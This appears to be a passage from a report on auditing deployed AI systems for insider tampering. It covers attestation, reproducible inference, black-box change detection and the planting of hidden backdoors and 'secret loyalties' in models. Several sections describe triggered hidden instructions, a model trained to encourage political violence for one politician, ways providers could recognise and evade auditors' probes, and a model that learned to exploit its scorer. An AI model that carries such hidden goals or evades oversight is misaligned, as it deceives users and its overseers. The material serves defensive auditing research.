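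Independent builds don't solve this if everyone uses the same compiler, because every build will be corrupted in the same way. In the 2000s, David A. Wheeler, a US computer scientist, worked out a countermeasure he called diverse double-compiling. It needs a second compiler, T, with a different origin from the suspect compiler, A.

1. Compile A's source with T. The result, A1, contains different machine code from A, because T translates in its own way, but it should behave as A's source prescribes.
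2. Compile A's source again, this time with A1. The result is A2.
3. Compare A2 with A, bit by bit.

If A has not been tampered with and was made by compiling its own source, A2 and A should be identical, since both were compiled from the same source by a compiler that behaves as that source specifies. If A contains Thompson's tricks, A2 will lack them and the two will differ. T only has to be free of a trap designed for A's source, and an auditor can repeat the test with several other compilers to make that more likely.

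Wheeler's method works well against Thompson's specific attack, but it depends on the compiler giving the same output every time, and it does not detect malicious lines that are visible in the source. Hardware could also interfere with every compiler on the machine, so a careful auditor would use different computers too.

### Attestation by the hardware

Even with all of these checks, outsiders must take the operator's word for what its servers have loaded. Attestation gives them a record signed by the hardware instead. When the machine starts, a security chip or the processor itself records the hash of each piece of software before it runs, then signs the combined result with a private key tied to the chip. An auditor supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signature, so that the operator can't reuse an old record. The auditor then compares the recorded hashes with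 the manifest.

Apple uses this idea in Private Cloud Compute, a service that runs some of the AI features on its devices. Apple publishes hashes of the server software in a public log, and a phone sends a request only to a server that attests to running software in the log. Users of ordinary chatbots have no such way to refuse an unapproved system. But Apple also designs the chips that sign the attestations, so its customers have to trust one part of Apple to report on another.

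Attestation is reliable only if the chip's key stays secret and the chip resists tampering by anyone with physical access. The second condition is a weak point against insiders, because the operator owns the building. In October 2025, academics from several US universities demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract attestation keys from recent server processors and use them to forge statements about what a machine was running. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to withstand such physical attacks. An engineer working remotely could not carry out this attack, but a company's leaders could send someone into the data centre to do it.

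Attested computing also slows the system, by about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chips according to Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) in *IMMACULATE*. They note that operators who use other chips, such as Google's or Amazon's, might need a costly redesign.

A chip usually records what the machine loaded only once, so its record won't show that someone changed a parameter in a database an hour later unless the loaded software checks for that. Like a signature, an attestation also doesn't show that anyone should have approved the system.

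### Why models rarely give the same bits twice

An auditor can hash a model's weights like any other file. Repeating a computation is harder. The auditor might train the model again to see whether the same weights come out, or ask the server the same question to see whether it gives the same answer. Both checks usually fail even when everyone is honest, because computers round after each addition, and the order of additions, which can vary between runs, affects the rounding.

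Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4.

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

In the first case, each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but in the second, they are added together first and their sum is large enough to affect the result. Real computers keep more digits, but the number formats common in AI keep only about two to seven, and a model performs billions of additions for each word. The chips split these sums into pieces and work on them in parallel, and how they split them can depend on the type of chip and on how many other customers' requests the server is handling. If two possible next words have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

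Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect in September 2025 by sending a large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They set the model's randomness to zero but still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words) and then began to diverge. When the researchers rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order however busy the server was, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds to do a job that had taken 26. Later that month, the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, reported an average slowdown of about 34% with a similar method.

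An audit can tolerate this overhead, but a company that serves millions of people would have to buy many more chips if each answer took a third longer. The repeated run also has to use the same type of chip and the same software, and the auditor needs the model's weights, which most leading companies won't hand over.

Another approach is to accept small differences and measure them. Guo and colleagues describe TopLoc, a 2025 method for models whose weights are public. The checker feeds the finished answer through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it again word by word. Cryptographic proofs can avoid revealing the weights, but existing systems for language models have to do the model's arithmetic in whole numbers, which is inefficient on modern chips.

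### Checking a training run

Deterministic arithmetic would also let an auditor check where a set of weights came from. In Verde, a system that the company Gensyn described in 2025, at least two parties carry out the same training run, using software that fixes the order of every addition, even across different types of chip. If their final weights match, the client accepts them. If not, a referee compares the parties' weights halfway through the run, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. In a run of a million steps, this finds the first disputed step after about 20 comparisons. The referee then finds the first disputed operation within that step and recomputes it. This takes the referee very little work, and the client gets the right result as long as at least one of the parties is honest.

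But the parties together do at least twice the work. For a model that costs $100 million to train, the second run would cost roughly another $100 million, and more if the stricter arithmetic slows it down. A company could save money by having an auditor repeat only randomly chosen stretches of training between saved copies of the weights. But if an insider interfered with one stretch in 1,000, an auditor who repeated ten of them would have a 1% chance of finding it.

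A successful repeat of the training run shows that the declared code and data produced these weights. That would have been useful at ByteDance, if the company's account of its intern is accurate. It would not help against an insider who put corrupted examples into the approved data, because even an untampered second run would use the same examples.

### A test of what judges miss

In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a manifest adds to looking at a system's answers. They treated a deployed model as a stack of six components and altered one at a time, trying to keep the answers to the test questions correct. They ran 120 tasks on the original system and each of the six altered versions, with three pairs of models and three repetitions, for a total of 7,560 scored answers. The tasks included answering factual questions, choosing a software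 tool and refusing to reveal a secret.

The manifest, which the paper calls a deployment-identity descriptor, has an entry for each component. The last column of the table shows how many of the altered system's answers a judge accepted. The judge, a small 2025 OpenAI model called GPT-5-nano, accepted 99.7% of the untouched system's answers.

| Component | What the descriptor records | Altered system's answers accepted |
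|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, with hashes of the software that prepares text for it | 98.6% |
| Prompt | Hash of the full prompt, after other software has filled it in | 99.4% |
| Tools | Hash of the tool descriptions and of the router that chooses among them | 95.0% |
| Retrieval | Hash of the search rules, identifier for the document collection | 94.6% |
| Runtime | Versions of the supporting software | 99.7% |
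| Postprocessing | Hash of the code that edits finished answers | 77.4% |

The AI judge, GPT-5-nano, accepted 94.1% of the altered systems' answers on average, compared with 88.6% for a simple program that scored answers by fixed rules. Su and colleagues conclude that stronger judges are worse at detecting tampering. The figures support this less clearly than the paper's title implies, because GPT-5-nano also accepted more of the untouched system's answers. The gap between its acceptance rates for untouched and altered systems was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 9 points for the fixed rules. But an older and smaller AI judge, Qwen3-8B, distinguished the systems slightly better than the rules did, with a gap of 10.6 points.

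Because judging quality differs from looking for tampering, the researchers also told GPT-5-nano to flag answers that seemed to come from a system that had departed from its declared policy. It flagged 54.0% of the clean answers and 52.6% of those from the system with an altered prompt, so its flags did not help distinguish the two. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and might do better where a change leaves some trace, but no judge can do better than guess if the answers are the same. Su and colleagues prove that any judge's chance of flagging the altered system after N questions can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most N × ε, where ε measures how much the two systems' answers differ on the test questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε at 0.0001, 100 questions give an advantage of at most one percentage point.

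An altered prompt can produce the same test answers as the approved one and still do harm. In one experiment, researchers planted an instruction that took effect only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. One model made the same decisions on the ordinary tests as it had before the change, but 81% of its answers were harmful on 58 questions that contained the trigger. A more capable model followed the hidden instruction every time.

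Comparing hashes detected every one of these changes and identified the altered component. This was almost guaranteed, because each change affected something listed in the manifest. Experiments that changed unlisted items were more informative. The original manifest left out the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the instructions end and the user's message begins. When the researchers hid the triggered instruction there, every hash still matched and the ordinary tests showed nothing, but 86% of the answers to triggered questions were harmful. Raising the randomness setting, which was also missing from the manifest, changed a third of the outputs without causing the check to fail.

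The descriptor in the table now covers the template. It also includes a hash of the full prompt, which, by xAI's account of the July 2025 incident, would have changed when Grok's old instructions returned. But people choose which components to list, and an insider who knows the list will look for something it omits. It seems safer to make the server refuse to load anything unlisted than to wait for somebody to notice an omission.

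A mismatch can also have a harmless cause. When the researchers reworded a prompt harmlessly, the hash changed even though the answers stayed the same. A company that edits its prompts every week would get an alert every week, and its staff might start dismissing the alerts the way Two Sigma's staff passed the tickets. Alerts should go to someone who can check each one against the approved entries in the change log. The experiments did not cover an insider who can forge the manifest itself. The researchers recommend signed build records or attestation for that case.

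### Auditing a model without seeing it

Guo and colleagues built IMMACULATE for customers who can't see a provider's servers. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model, a hash that binds the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. For each word of an answer, the server then records the scores used to choose it, and it sends the customer a hash of that record along with the answer. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for proof only after receiving an answer.

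The provider supplies the proof by running the committed model again with more precise arithmetic. The rerun might choose a different word at some point, so the software makes it follow the words of the original answer and compares the two sets of scores at each step. If the server ran the model as committed, the scores differ only by rounding. In such a run of one model with 70 billion weights, the scores differed by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.017% of the steps. That share rose to 1.7% when the researchers ran the same model with less precise arithmetic, and to 11% when they replaced it with a much smaller model.

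The auditor flags an answer if too many of its steps have large gaps. With the threshold set to flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000, the method caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of the answers computed with arithmetic that takes less computation, and between 42% and 99% of those from a smaller model. The researchers extrapolated the false-alarm rate from a statistical model, because they tested only a few thousand answers and the method flagged none of the honest ones.

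Catching 1% of bad answers is enough if the provider cheats often. If it cheats on a tenth of all queries, each audit has one chance in 1,000 of exposing it, and the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of at least one detection is

log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

Guo and colleagues would audit 3,000 queries a day and raise an alarm only on days with at least four flagged answers, to avoid accusing an honest provider. A dishonest provider would then have about a 35% chance of being caught each day, and about a two-in-a-million chance of going undetected for a month.

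Keeping the records slowed the servers by between 0.3% and 1%. Proving an audited answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it, so 3,000 proofs take about as much time as one to three million ordinary answers, a small burden for a service that handles a billion answers a day. The researchers present the method as needing no trusted hardware, but their prototype produced its proofs inside a protected area of an Intel processor. The prototype needs no special AI chips, but it still relies on a type of processor that TEE.fail attacked. Purely mathematical proofs would remove that dependence but require much more computation.

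The method is better suited to catching a company that cheats to save money than an insider who wants to change particular answers. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of queries, because cheating less would save it little. Someone who wants to change what a chatbot tells people about one politician might need to alter only one answer in a million. If auditing an altered answer had a 1% chance of exposing the change, random audits would have to cover about 300 million queries to have a 95% chance of catching the insider. The commitment also covers only the model. If the provider uses a system prompt hidden from customers and hasn't committed to it as well, an insider could change the prompt and still produce a valid proof by running the approved weights.

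Besides auditing answers at random, a customer could demand proof for a single suspicious answer, however rare such answers are. Every answer arrives with its own hash, and the provider keeps the scores behind it for audits. It keeps them only for a set period, so the customer would have to ask before the provider deletes them.

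## Can tampering be detected from a system's answers?

Regulators, customers and journalists usually have no manifest to check and no proof of what the server ran. They can only run black-box tests, in which they send the system inputs and examine the outputs. They can ask a chatbot almost anything, as often as they can afford, but for a system that scores people they may have to rely on results from cases they did not choose.

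Language models pick their words partly at random, so an auditor who gets a different answer to the same question than she got last month has learned very little about whether the system was tampered with. She needs to compare many old answers with many new ones.

### Comparing old answers with new ones

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The auditor collects answers to a fixed set of prompts at two different times, or collects one set from the provider and another from a copy of the model that she trusts. She then calculates

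distance = average similarity among old answers + average similarity among new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new answers

Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy. The measure of similarity is crude. It counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token.

Suppose a model answered a prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran" in January, and with "a dog sat" and "a dog ran" in June. The two January answers have the same word in two positions, as do the two June answers. A January answer and a June answer have the same word in 0.5 positions on average, so the distance between the two months' answers is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

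The auditor checks whether 3 is a large distance by shuffling the four answers into new pairs and calculating the distance again. The other two possible pairings give 0 and −3. The real split gives the largest distance, but with only three possible splits, that would happen by chance one time in three. With hundreds of answers, she can try a thousand shuffles. If fewer than 5% of them give a distance as large as the real one, she concludes that the model has changed. This test wrongly flags an unchanged model about 5% of the time.

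Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts, each asking a model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and an average of ten answers per prompt. They altered models in ways a provider might, such as by storing the weights less precisely to save money (quantization), and the test detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It also detected a model further trained on 1,000 examples of computer code, although none of the prompts involved code. An insider who retrains a model for one purpose may therefore change its answers on unrelated subjects.

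In summer 2024, three researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and the answers from 11 did not match the weights Meta had published. Some were further from the original than an entirely different model's answers would have been. Cost-cutting or faulty settings could explain all of these mismatches. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. Their paper discloses the connection and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

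*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) re-tested the method on quantized versions of smaller models and got weaker results. The detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, about what false alarms alone would produce at the usual setting. Copies of the same model could also look far apart when they ran on different software. For models with public weights, *DiFR* (2025) describes a newer test that ranks the provider's answer against typically 100 answers from the auditor's own copy. If the models match, the ranks should be evenly spread.

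Comparing a provider's results over time avoids some of the problems caused by providers using different software, but it can't reveal a change made before the first visit. A feature like Practice Fusion's pain alert, which offered extended-release opioids from the day it launched, would show no change.

### Watching the probabilities

For customers who ask, some providers also return the highest of the probabilities from which the model picked each token, as logarithms. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log probabilities that come with it. After repeating this several times they calculate

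S = (1/k) × Σ |old average − new average|

where the averages are of one token's log probability and the sum covers all k tokens that appeared. The values wobble even when nothing has changed, because of the rounding differences described in the previous section, so the researchers use shuffling again to judge whether S is unusually large.

They compared the method with two older ones on 290 altered versions of five open models. The alterations ranged from barely noticeable to severe. In the table, accuracy is the chance that a test gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

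| Test | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Token probabilities after "x" | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The new method could detect a single step of further training. Its price also matters, because someone who can afford hourly checks will catch a change that an insider makes on Monday and undoes on Friday, while a monthly test would probably miss it.

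The researchers then monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, but xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. So it isn't known how many of the 37 were real or what caused them.

Providers can also withdraw the access this method needs. Only 23% of the services the researchers reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began rejecting OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 tokens, which makes a one-token test more expensive.

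### Prompts that small changes disturb

A behavioural fingerprint is a set of test inputs and expected responses used to recognise a model from its outputs. Most questions make poor test inputs because a slightly altered model will still give the same answer, such as Paris when asked for the capital of France.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look instead for prompts that leave a model evenly split between two first tokens. They call these border inputs. Why they are so sensitive follows from how a model turns its internal scores into probabilities:

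probability of token A / probability of token B = e^((score of A − score of B) / T)

When the temperature T, the setting that controls randomness, is 0.01, two tokens A and B with equal scores each appear half the time. If a small edit to the model raises A's score by 0.05, the ratio of A's probability to B's becomes e⁵, or about 148, and A appears 99% of the time. If A had started with a lead of 2, the same edit would have moved the ratio from e²⁰⁰ to e²⁰⁵, and the auditor would have seen A every time both before and after the edit.

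Finding border inputs doesn't require access to the weights. The software sends short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps any that produce different first tokens. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 commercial services they tried. Each later check needs only three answers to each of five prompts. In laboratory tests, the method reached an accuracy of 0.9 for about $2 a year, while a version of Model Equality Testing adapted to zero temperature cost $67 to reach 0.88.

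They also monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a notice in Together AI's public changelog that on January 29 the company had started sending requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

Fingerprints can use ordinary sentences too. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) sent 800 short requests per check, drawn from a fixed set of such prompts. Their system detected a swapped model, a version upgrade, different serving software and less precise weights at the next check. It took 18 hourly checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The system adds up evidence over successive checks before it raises an alarm. This helps limit false alarms, since a separate test every hour with a 5% false-alarm rate would go off more than once a day, on average, on a model that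 never changed.

Related methods aim to identify the model behind a service. In a study of 165 models, *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that about a hundred one-token questions were enough to check a claimed identity with an error rate below 11%. Such a check could expose a cheap model sold as an expensive one. It would be less effective against tampering, because an altered copy of the right model may still closely resemble the original. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) notes more generally that evidence about a model's family does not establish its exact version or which model handled a particular request.

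### The Fingerprinting Paradox

All these tests rely on the provider treating the auditor like any other customer. A provider that recognised the auditor's questions could answer them with an untouched copy of the model and give everyone else the altered one. Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests in much the same way. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, argue that a test input's sensitivity makes it easier to recognise.

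If tampering changes the answers to test inputs more often than the answers to ordinary inputs, a provider can run each incoming query through the original model and an altered one, and treat the query as a test if the two disagree. In the paper's experiments, tampering changed the answers to the most sensitive test inputs 49% of the time and to ordinary inputs 7% of the time. This rule would therefore recognise 49% of the tests and correctly pass 93% of the ordinary queries, for an average of 71%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The paper's theorem states that the best possible rule always achieves an average of at least (1 + gap) / 2, where the gap is the difference between the two rates of change, here 0.42.

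Hoque and colleagues experimented on image classifiers that return only a label, such as the type of road sign in a photograph. They applied five published ways of making sensitive test images to nine classifiers, with 30 altered versions of each classifier. The alterations included light retraining, hidden responses to a trigger, and less precise weights. The researchers then trained software to spot the test images, using the classifier's scores and internal activity and, for one method, properties of the image itself. When the auditor's method was known, the software recognised between 96% and 100% of the test images and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of the ordinary ones.

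The next table shows how many images an auditor must send for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels. The figures without filtering follow from the rates at which labels changed in the experiments.

| Test images | Provider does not filter | Provider filters what it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| SDBF | about 30 | at least 708,000 |
| IBSF | about 30 | 96,400 |
| PublicCheck | about 50 | 4,082 |
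| MiSentry | about 70 | 2,589 |
| SSF | about 120 | 151,400 |
| Ordinary images | about 220 | 221 |

Once the provider filtered incoming images, plain photographs were the cheapest test by a wide margin. The researchers also designed test images to resemble ordinary ones in the classifier's internal activity. These were harder to recognise as tests, but their labels changed 7.2% of the time, barely more often than the 7.1% for ordinary images.

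The theorem explains only part of this result. SSF's images were not much more sensitive than ordinary ones, so the theorem guarantees the provider an average of only 53%, yet the software recognised nearly all of them. It probably did so mostly from traces left by the way SSF makes its images, and a better method might leave fewer. The provider also does worse if it has to guess the auditor's method. Software trained on the other four methods missed 46% of PublicCheck's images and about a third of MiSentry's. In the pairing most favourable to the auditor, she needed only 66 images.

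None of the experiments involved a language model, but the theorem doesn't depend on images. A lone "x" arriving every hour from the same account would be easy for a provider to spot, and Chauvin and colleagues concede that a provider could give their probes special treatment. They argue that getting caught doing so would damage the provider more than an undisclosed update would. An auditor can make her probes harder to recognize by asking the kinds of questions customers ask, from several accounts and at irregular times, but she will need more of them.

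Filtering also requires someone to keep two versions of the system running and build the software that chooses between them. A company's leaders could order that, but an employee who adds a line to a system prompt without permission probably could not set it up unnoticed.

### Auditing a scoring system by its outcomes

For software that approves loans or selects people for investigation, an auditor can track the rate of each outcome over time. The imaginary benefit office scores 1,000 claimants a month and normally investigates 10% of them. Chance alone typically moves that rate by about one percentage point a month (√(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) = 0.0095). If somebody lowers the threshold from 60 to 50, adding the 4% of claimants who score 55 or 60, the rate rises to 14%. The four-point rise is more than four times the usual variation, and a monthly chart would show it straight away.

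But rates also move when different people enter the system, as happened when US Immigration and Customs Enforcement edited its risk tool in 2015. Resubmitting old cases avoids that problem because the people stay the same. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a measure that also suits scoring systems:

drift = probability that the old and new versions give different outcomes for the same request

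In the benefit office the drift would be 4%. *RADE* cautions that the measure misses changes that don't affect the type of outcome. If a claimant's score rises from 20 to 50 while the threshold stays at 60, she is still not investigated and the drift is zero, so an auditor should compare the scores as well. The auditor also has to keep the date fixed, because the office counts missed appointments in the past year, and a claimant's score would fall as old ones expired even if nobody had changed the rules.

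This method would have exposed the 2017 removal of "release" from the immigration tool's recommendations almost at once. The tool had recommended release for 69% of low-risk New Yorkers, so if someone had resubmitted three of their cases at random after the change, there would have been a 97% chance that at least one recommendation was different. However, nobody outside the agency could have run this test, because outsiders could not submit cases.

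From March 17 to April 6, 2022, Equifax, one of the big US credit bureaus, sent lenders wrong credit scores because of an error, not tampering. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that the company had introduced "test code" into a live scoring server. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 consumers had their scores move by 25 points or more, and that a moved score need not change a lender's decision. Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from lenders, warned its clients on June 1 that about 12% of the scores from those weeks might be wrong, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers*. Equifax did not issue a public statement until August (Fortune, 2022). In 2025 it agreed to pay a $15 million penalty for this and other failings.

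If 12% of scores were wrong, rescoring 24 old files would have had a 95% chance of including at least one affected file. A lender could not have reliably told errors from real changes, because people's credit files and scores change whenever they pay or miss a bill. Equifax itself could have run this test, as could a regulator with the right to submit invented files that never change.

### How many probes are enough?

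That figure of 24 comes from a short calculation. If tampering affects a share p of all queries, one random probe misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent probes all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one probe hits an affected query is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The binomial reasoning is the same as in the Sofia juror case. A 95% chance requires n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small.

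| Share of queries affected | Probes for a 95% chance of hitting one |
|---|---|
| 12% (Equifax's scores) | 24 |
| 4% (the benefit office's lower threshold) | 74 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

At one probe a second, 3,000 probes take 50 minutes and three million take 35 days. An auditor who recognises only half of the altered answers she gets needs twice as many probes. The same calculation applies to cryptographic audits of randomly chosen answers.

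Knowing where to look helps far more than asking more questions. In Zhengzhou, a city of 12 million, an auditor would have had to check the health codes of about 80,000 random people for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 446 depositors who had come there. With the banks' customer lists, she would have had to check very few. Similarly, a journalist who suspects that a chatbot has new instructions about one politician should ask it about that politician.

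Tests that compare distributions can sometimes escape this limit. Retraining a model tends to shift its probabilities everywhere, and an edit to the system prompt about one topic may affect even the response to "x". The auditor would then learn that something had changed, though not what, without asking about the topic. But if the insider leaves the model unchanged and adds separate software that acts only on messages containing a certain name, the probabilities after "x" don't change and she again needs 3/p probes. p is practically zero for a secret loyalty that responds only to an obscure phrase.

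### False alarms and version notices

Most changes that these tests detect are probably innocent. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system raised an alarm about a model served by the provider Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched hardware suppliers. At another provider, DeepInfra, the system had signalled a change at nearly every check during November. Alarms this frequent are useless for finding tampering, even if each one reflects a real difference.

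The monitoring of token probabilities found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 years of combined observation, or 0.86 per service per year. Suppose, for illustration, that an insider tampers with a service once in 100 years of operation. At that rate of alarms, an auditor would see about 86 over the 100 years, one of them caused by tampering. Few people would investigate all 86 as carefully as a case of tampering deserves. If the providers had published honest notices that accounted for 80 of the alarms, six would remain, and each would have a one-in-six chance of being tampering, which is well worth investigating.

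Current notices fall well short of that. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine AI developers on what they disclose after release. Eight keep public release notes, but only two explicitly flag changes that matter for safety. All nine give their models versioned names, but only two publish a central list showing which version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently refers to. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. A single researcher did the scoring, though a second checked the evidence. The results cover only what outsiders can see.

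None of the seven companies that offer both a chatbot and an API says which exact version its chatbot is running. Nearly all the methods above use the API, so auditors may not be testing the same version that the chatbot runs. The unauthorised edits to Grok's prompt in 2025 affected the version on X, so tests of xAI's API might have missed them.

Testing can also breach a provider's terms of service. Six of the nine companies either restrict benchmarking or ban competitive uses in terms that could include it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test in good faith for research or oversight. They also propose requiring companies to disclose, within a fixed period, any change to a system prompt, filter, router or similar component.

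Customers can partly protect themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that a business run its own fixed set of tests on each update and hold back any update that fails. This works only if the provider lets customers stay on the old version in the meantime.

An auditor can test a company's version notice against the model's answers. If the company states that the model has not changed since March 3 and the answers shift on March 20, either the statement is wrong or something happened that the company did not know about. Replicate, a service that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a hash of its contents. Customers can see whether the label has changed, but they have to trust that Replicate's servers run the version it describes.

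An insider could still hide a change in an announced update. The auditor would expect the answers to shift that day, and the altered model would become her new baseline. A notice that lists the changed components makes this harder. If a company announces only a new filter on finished answers, and the probabilities after "x" change the same night, the auditor has a specific discrepancy to ask about.

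## Can tests find a loyalty hidden in a model's weights?

If an engineer slips slanted examples into a company's training data before the company approves the finished model, the approved model already has the slant. Comparing hashes or comparing the model's answers over time would then find nothing wrong. An auditor has to find the slant in the model itself or in the data it was trained on.

The most serious form of insider tampering is a secret loyalty, where someone deliberately gives a model an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. Researchers call that actor the principal. It could be a government, a company or one executive.

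### How does a loyalty differ from a backdoor?

Most research on hidden behaviour concerns backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input, and then does something the attacker chose in advance. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (Kwon, 2026) argues that an attacker who plants a loyalty chooses only the goal. The model has to work out when to act and what would serve the person or group it is loyal to, so there may be no trigger for a defender to reconstruct.

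Many cases fall in between. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al.) uses two scales, how wide a range of situations activates the behaviour and how freely the model chooses its actions. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises both. These examples involve an imaginary minister.

| | Fixed action | Action the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
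| **Narrow activation** | Praises the minister's bill when a message contains a set phrase | Does whatever would help the minister once someone enters a password |
| **Broad activation** | Praises the minister whenever politics comes up | Helps the minister in any task that offers a safe opportunity |

The top-left cell describes an ordinary backdoor. It is still unclear whether anyone can reliably train a model to do what the bottom-right cell describes.

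### An experiment with a loyal model

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) reports tests on altered versions of Qwen-2.5, an open model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The altered models encouraged users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence or sabotage, if the user held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. They did so in about 70% of test conversations that met both conditions, compared with at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's views were not extreme and at most 1% where a different politician stood to gain.

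The researchers then tried five black-box techniques, including asking the model directly, writing the start of its answer, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. They varied how much the auditor knew and collected 30 answers for each combination. They also tested four more altered models for comparison, for a total of seven.

An auditor who knew only that models can have secret loyalties did not detect the loyalty, and neither did one who knew which situation triggered it but not whom it served. None of the seven models' 3,150 answers to auditors with that much knowledge or less revealed it. When the auditor knew which politician the loyalty served but not the situation, the best result was 5 revealing answers out of 30 (17%), from direct questions to the middle-sized model. Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, could not reliably tell the altered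 models from untouched ones without knowing the politician.

An auditor who knows both the politician and the situation is confirming a suspicion, and even that was difficult. In Petri's conversations, the three main models behaved loyally 40–50% of the time, but the smallest unmodified model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time. Comparing results across politicians was more informative. With the five simpler techniques, the middle-sized model showed loyal behaviour in 18% of answers about its real principal and 4–8% of answers about four other politicians.

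An auditor could run that comparison for every plausible principal. Kwon notes that the list of principals is long but finite, which is an advantage over searching for an arbitrary trigger phrase. Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search too expensive, because each principal has to be paired with each possible situation. Testing 50 principals in 100 situations, with 20 conversations per pair, would take 100,000 conversations. A company that spends $100 million on a training run could probably afford that. It would be harder to make sure that the situations tested include one in which the model acts on its loyalty.

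The audits may also have failed partly because the loyalty was fragile. Three of the comparison models behaved loyally in 56–65% of the researchers' own test conversations, but in only 3 of 300 conversations with Petri. A loyalty that fragile would be less useful to an attacker.

### Would the training data have given it away?

Lamerton and Roger also tested an auditor who could see the training data. They mixed the poisoned conversations with growing amounts of ordinary ones, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and had a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each one was. The table covers the conversations that got the highest rating.

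| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Given the highest rating | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The percentages fell mainly because there was less poison to find, not because the monitor got worse. It raised two false alarms in every sample. Overall, it caught roughly 40% of the poisoned conversations and wrongly flagged about 2% of the ordinary ones. If those rates held with one poisoned conversation in 1,000, only about one flag in 50 would be correct. A company could still investigate that many flags, particularly if the correct ones all pointed to the same source.

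These rates are rough because they come from a handful of flagged conversations. The poisoned data was also blatant: it included encouragement to commit violence. Data that taught a model to slant its policy advice slightly would be much harder to spot. Even so, monitoring did not require knowing whom the model served, whereas questioning the finished model without that knowledge had found nothing.

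Diluting the poisoned data with ordinary conversations barely weakened the loyalty, but the researchers kept the amount of poisoned data roughly constant, so the experiment doesn't show that a loyalty can be planted with very little data. An ordinary backdoor took hold in the same model after fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000. If that difference holds for larger models, planting a loyalty leaves much more evidence in the data than planting an ordinary backdoor.

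### What did earlier auditors have access to?

In a more encouraging exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025, four teams looked for a hidden objective in a model without knowing what it was. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers during training, even when this made the answers worse for users. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the three teams with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

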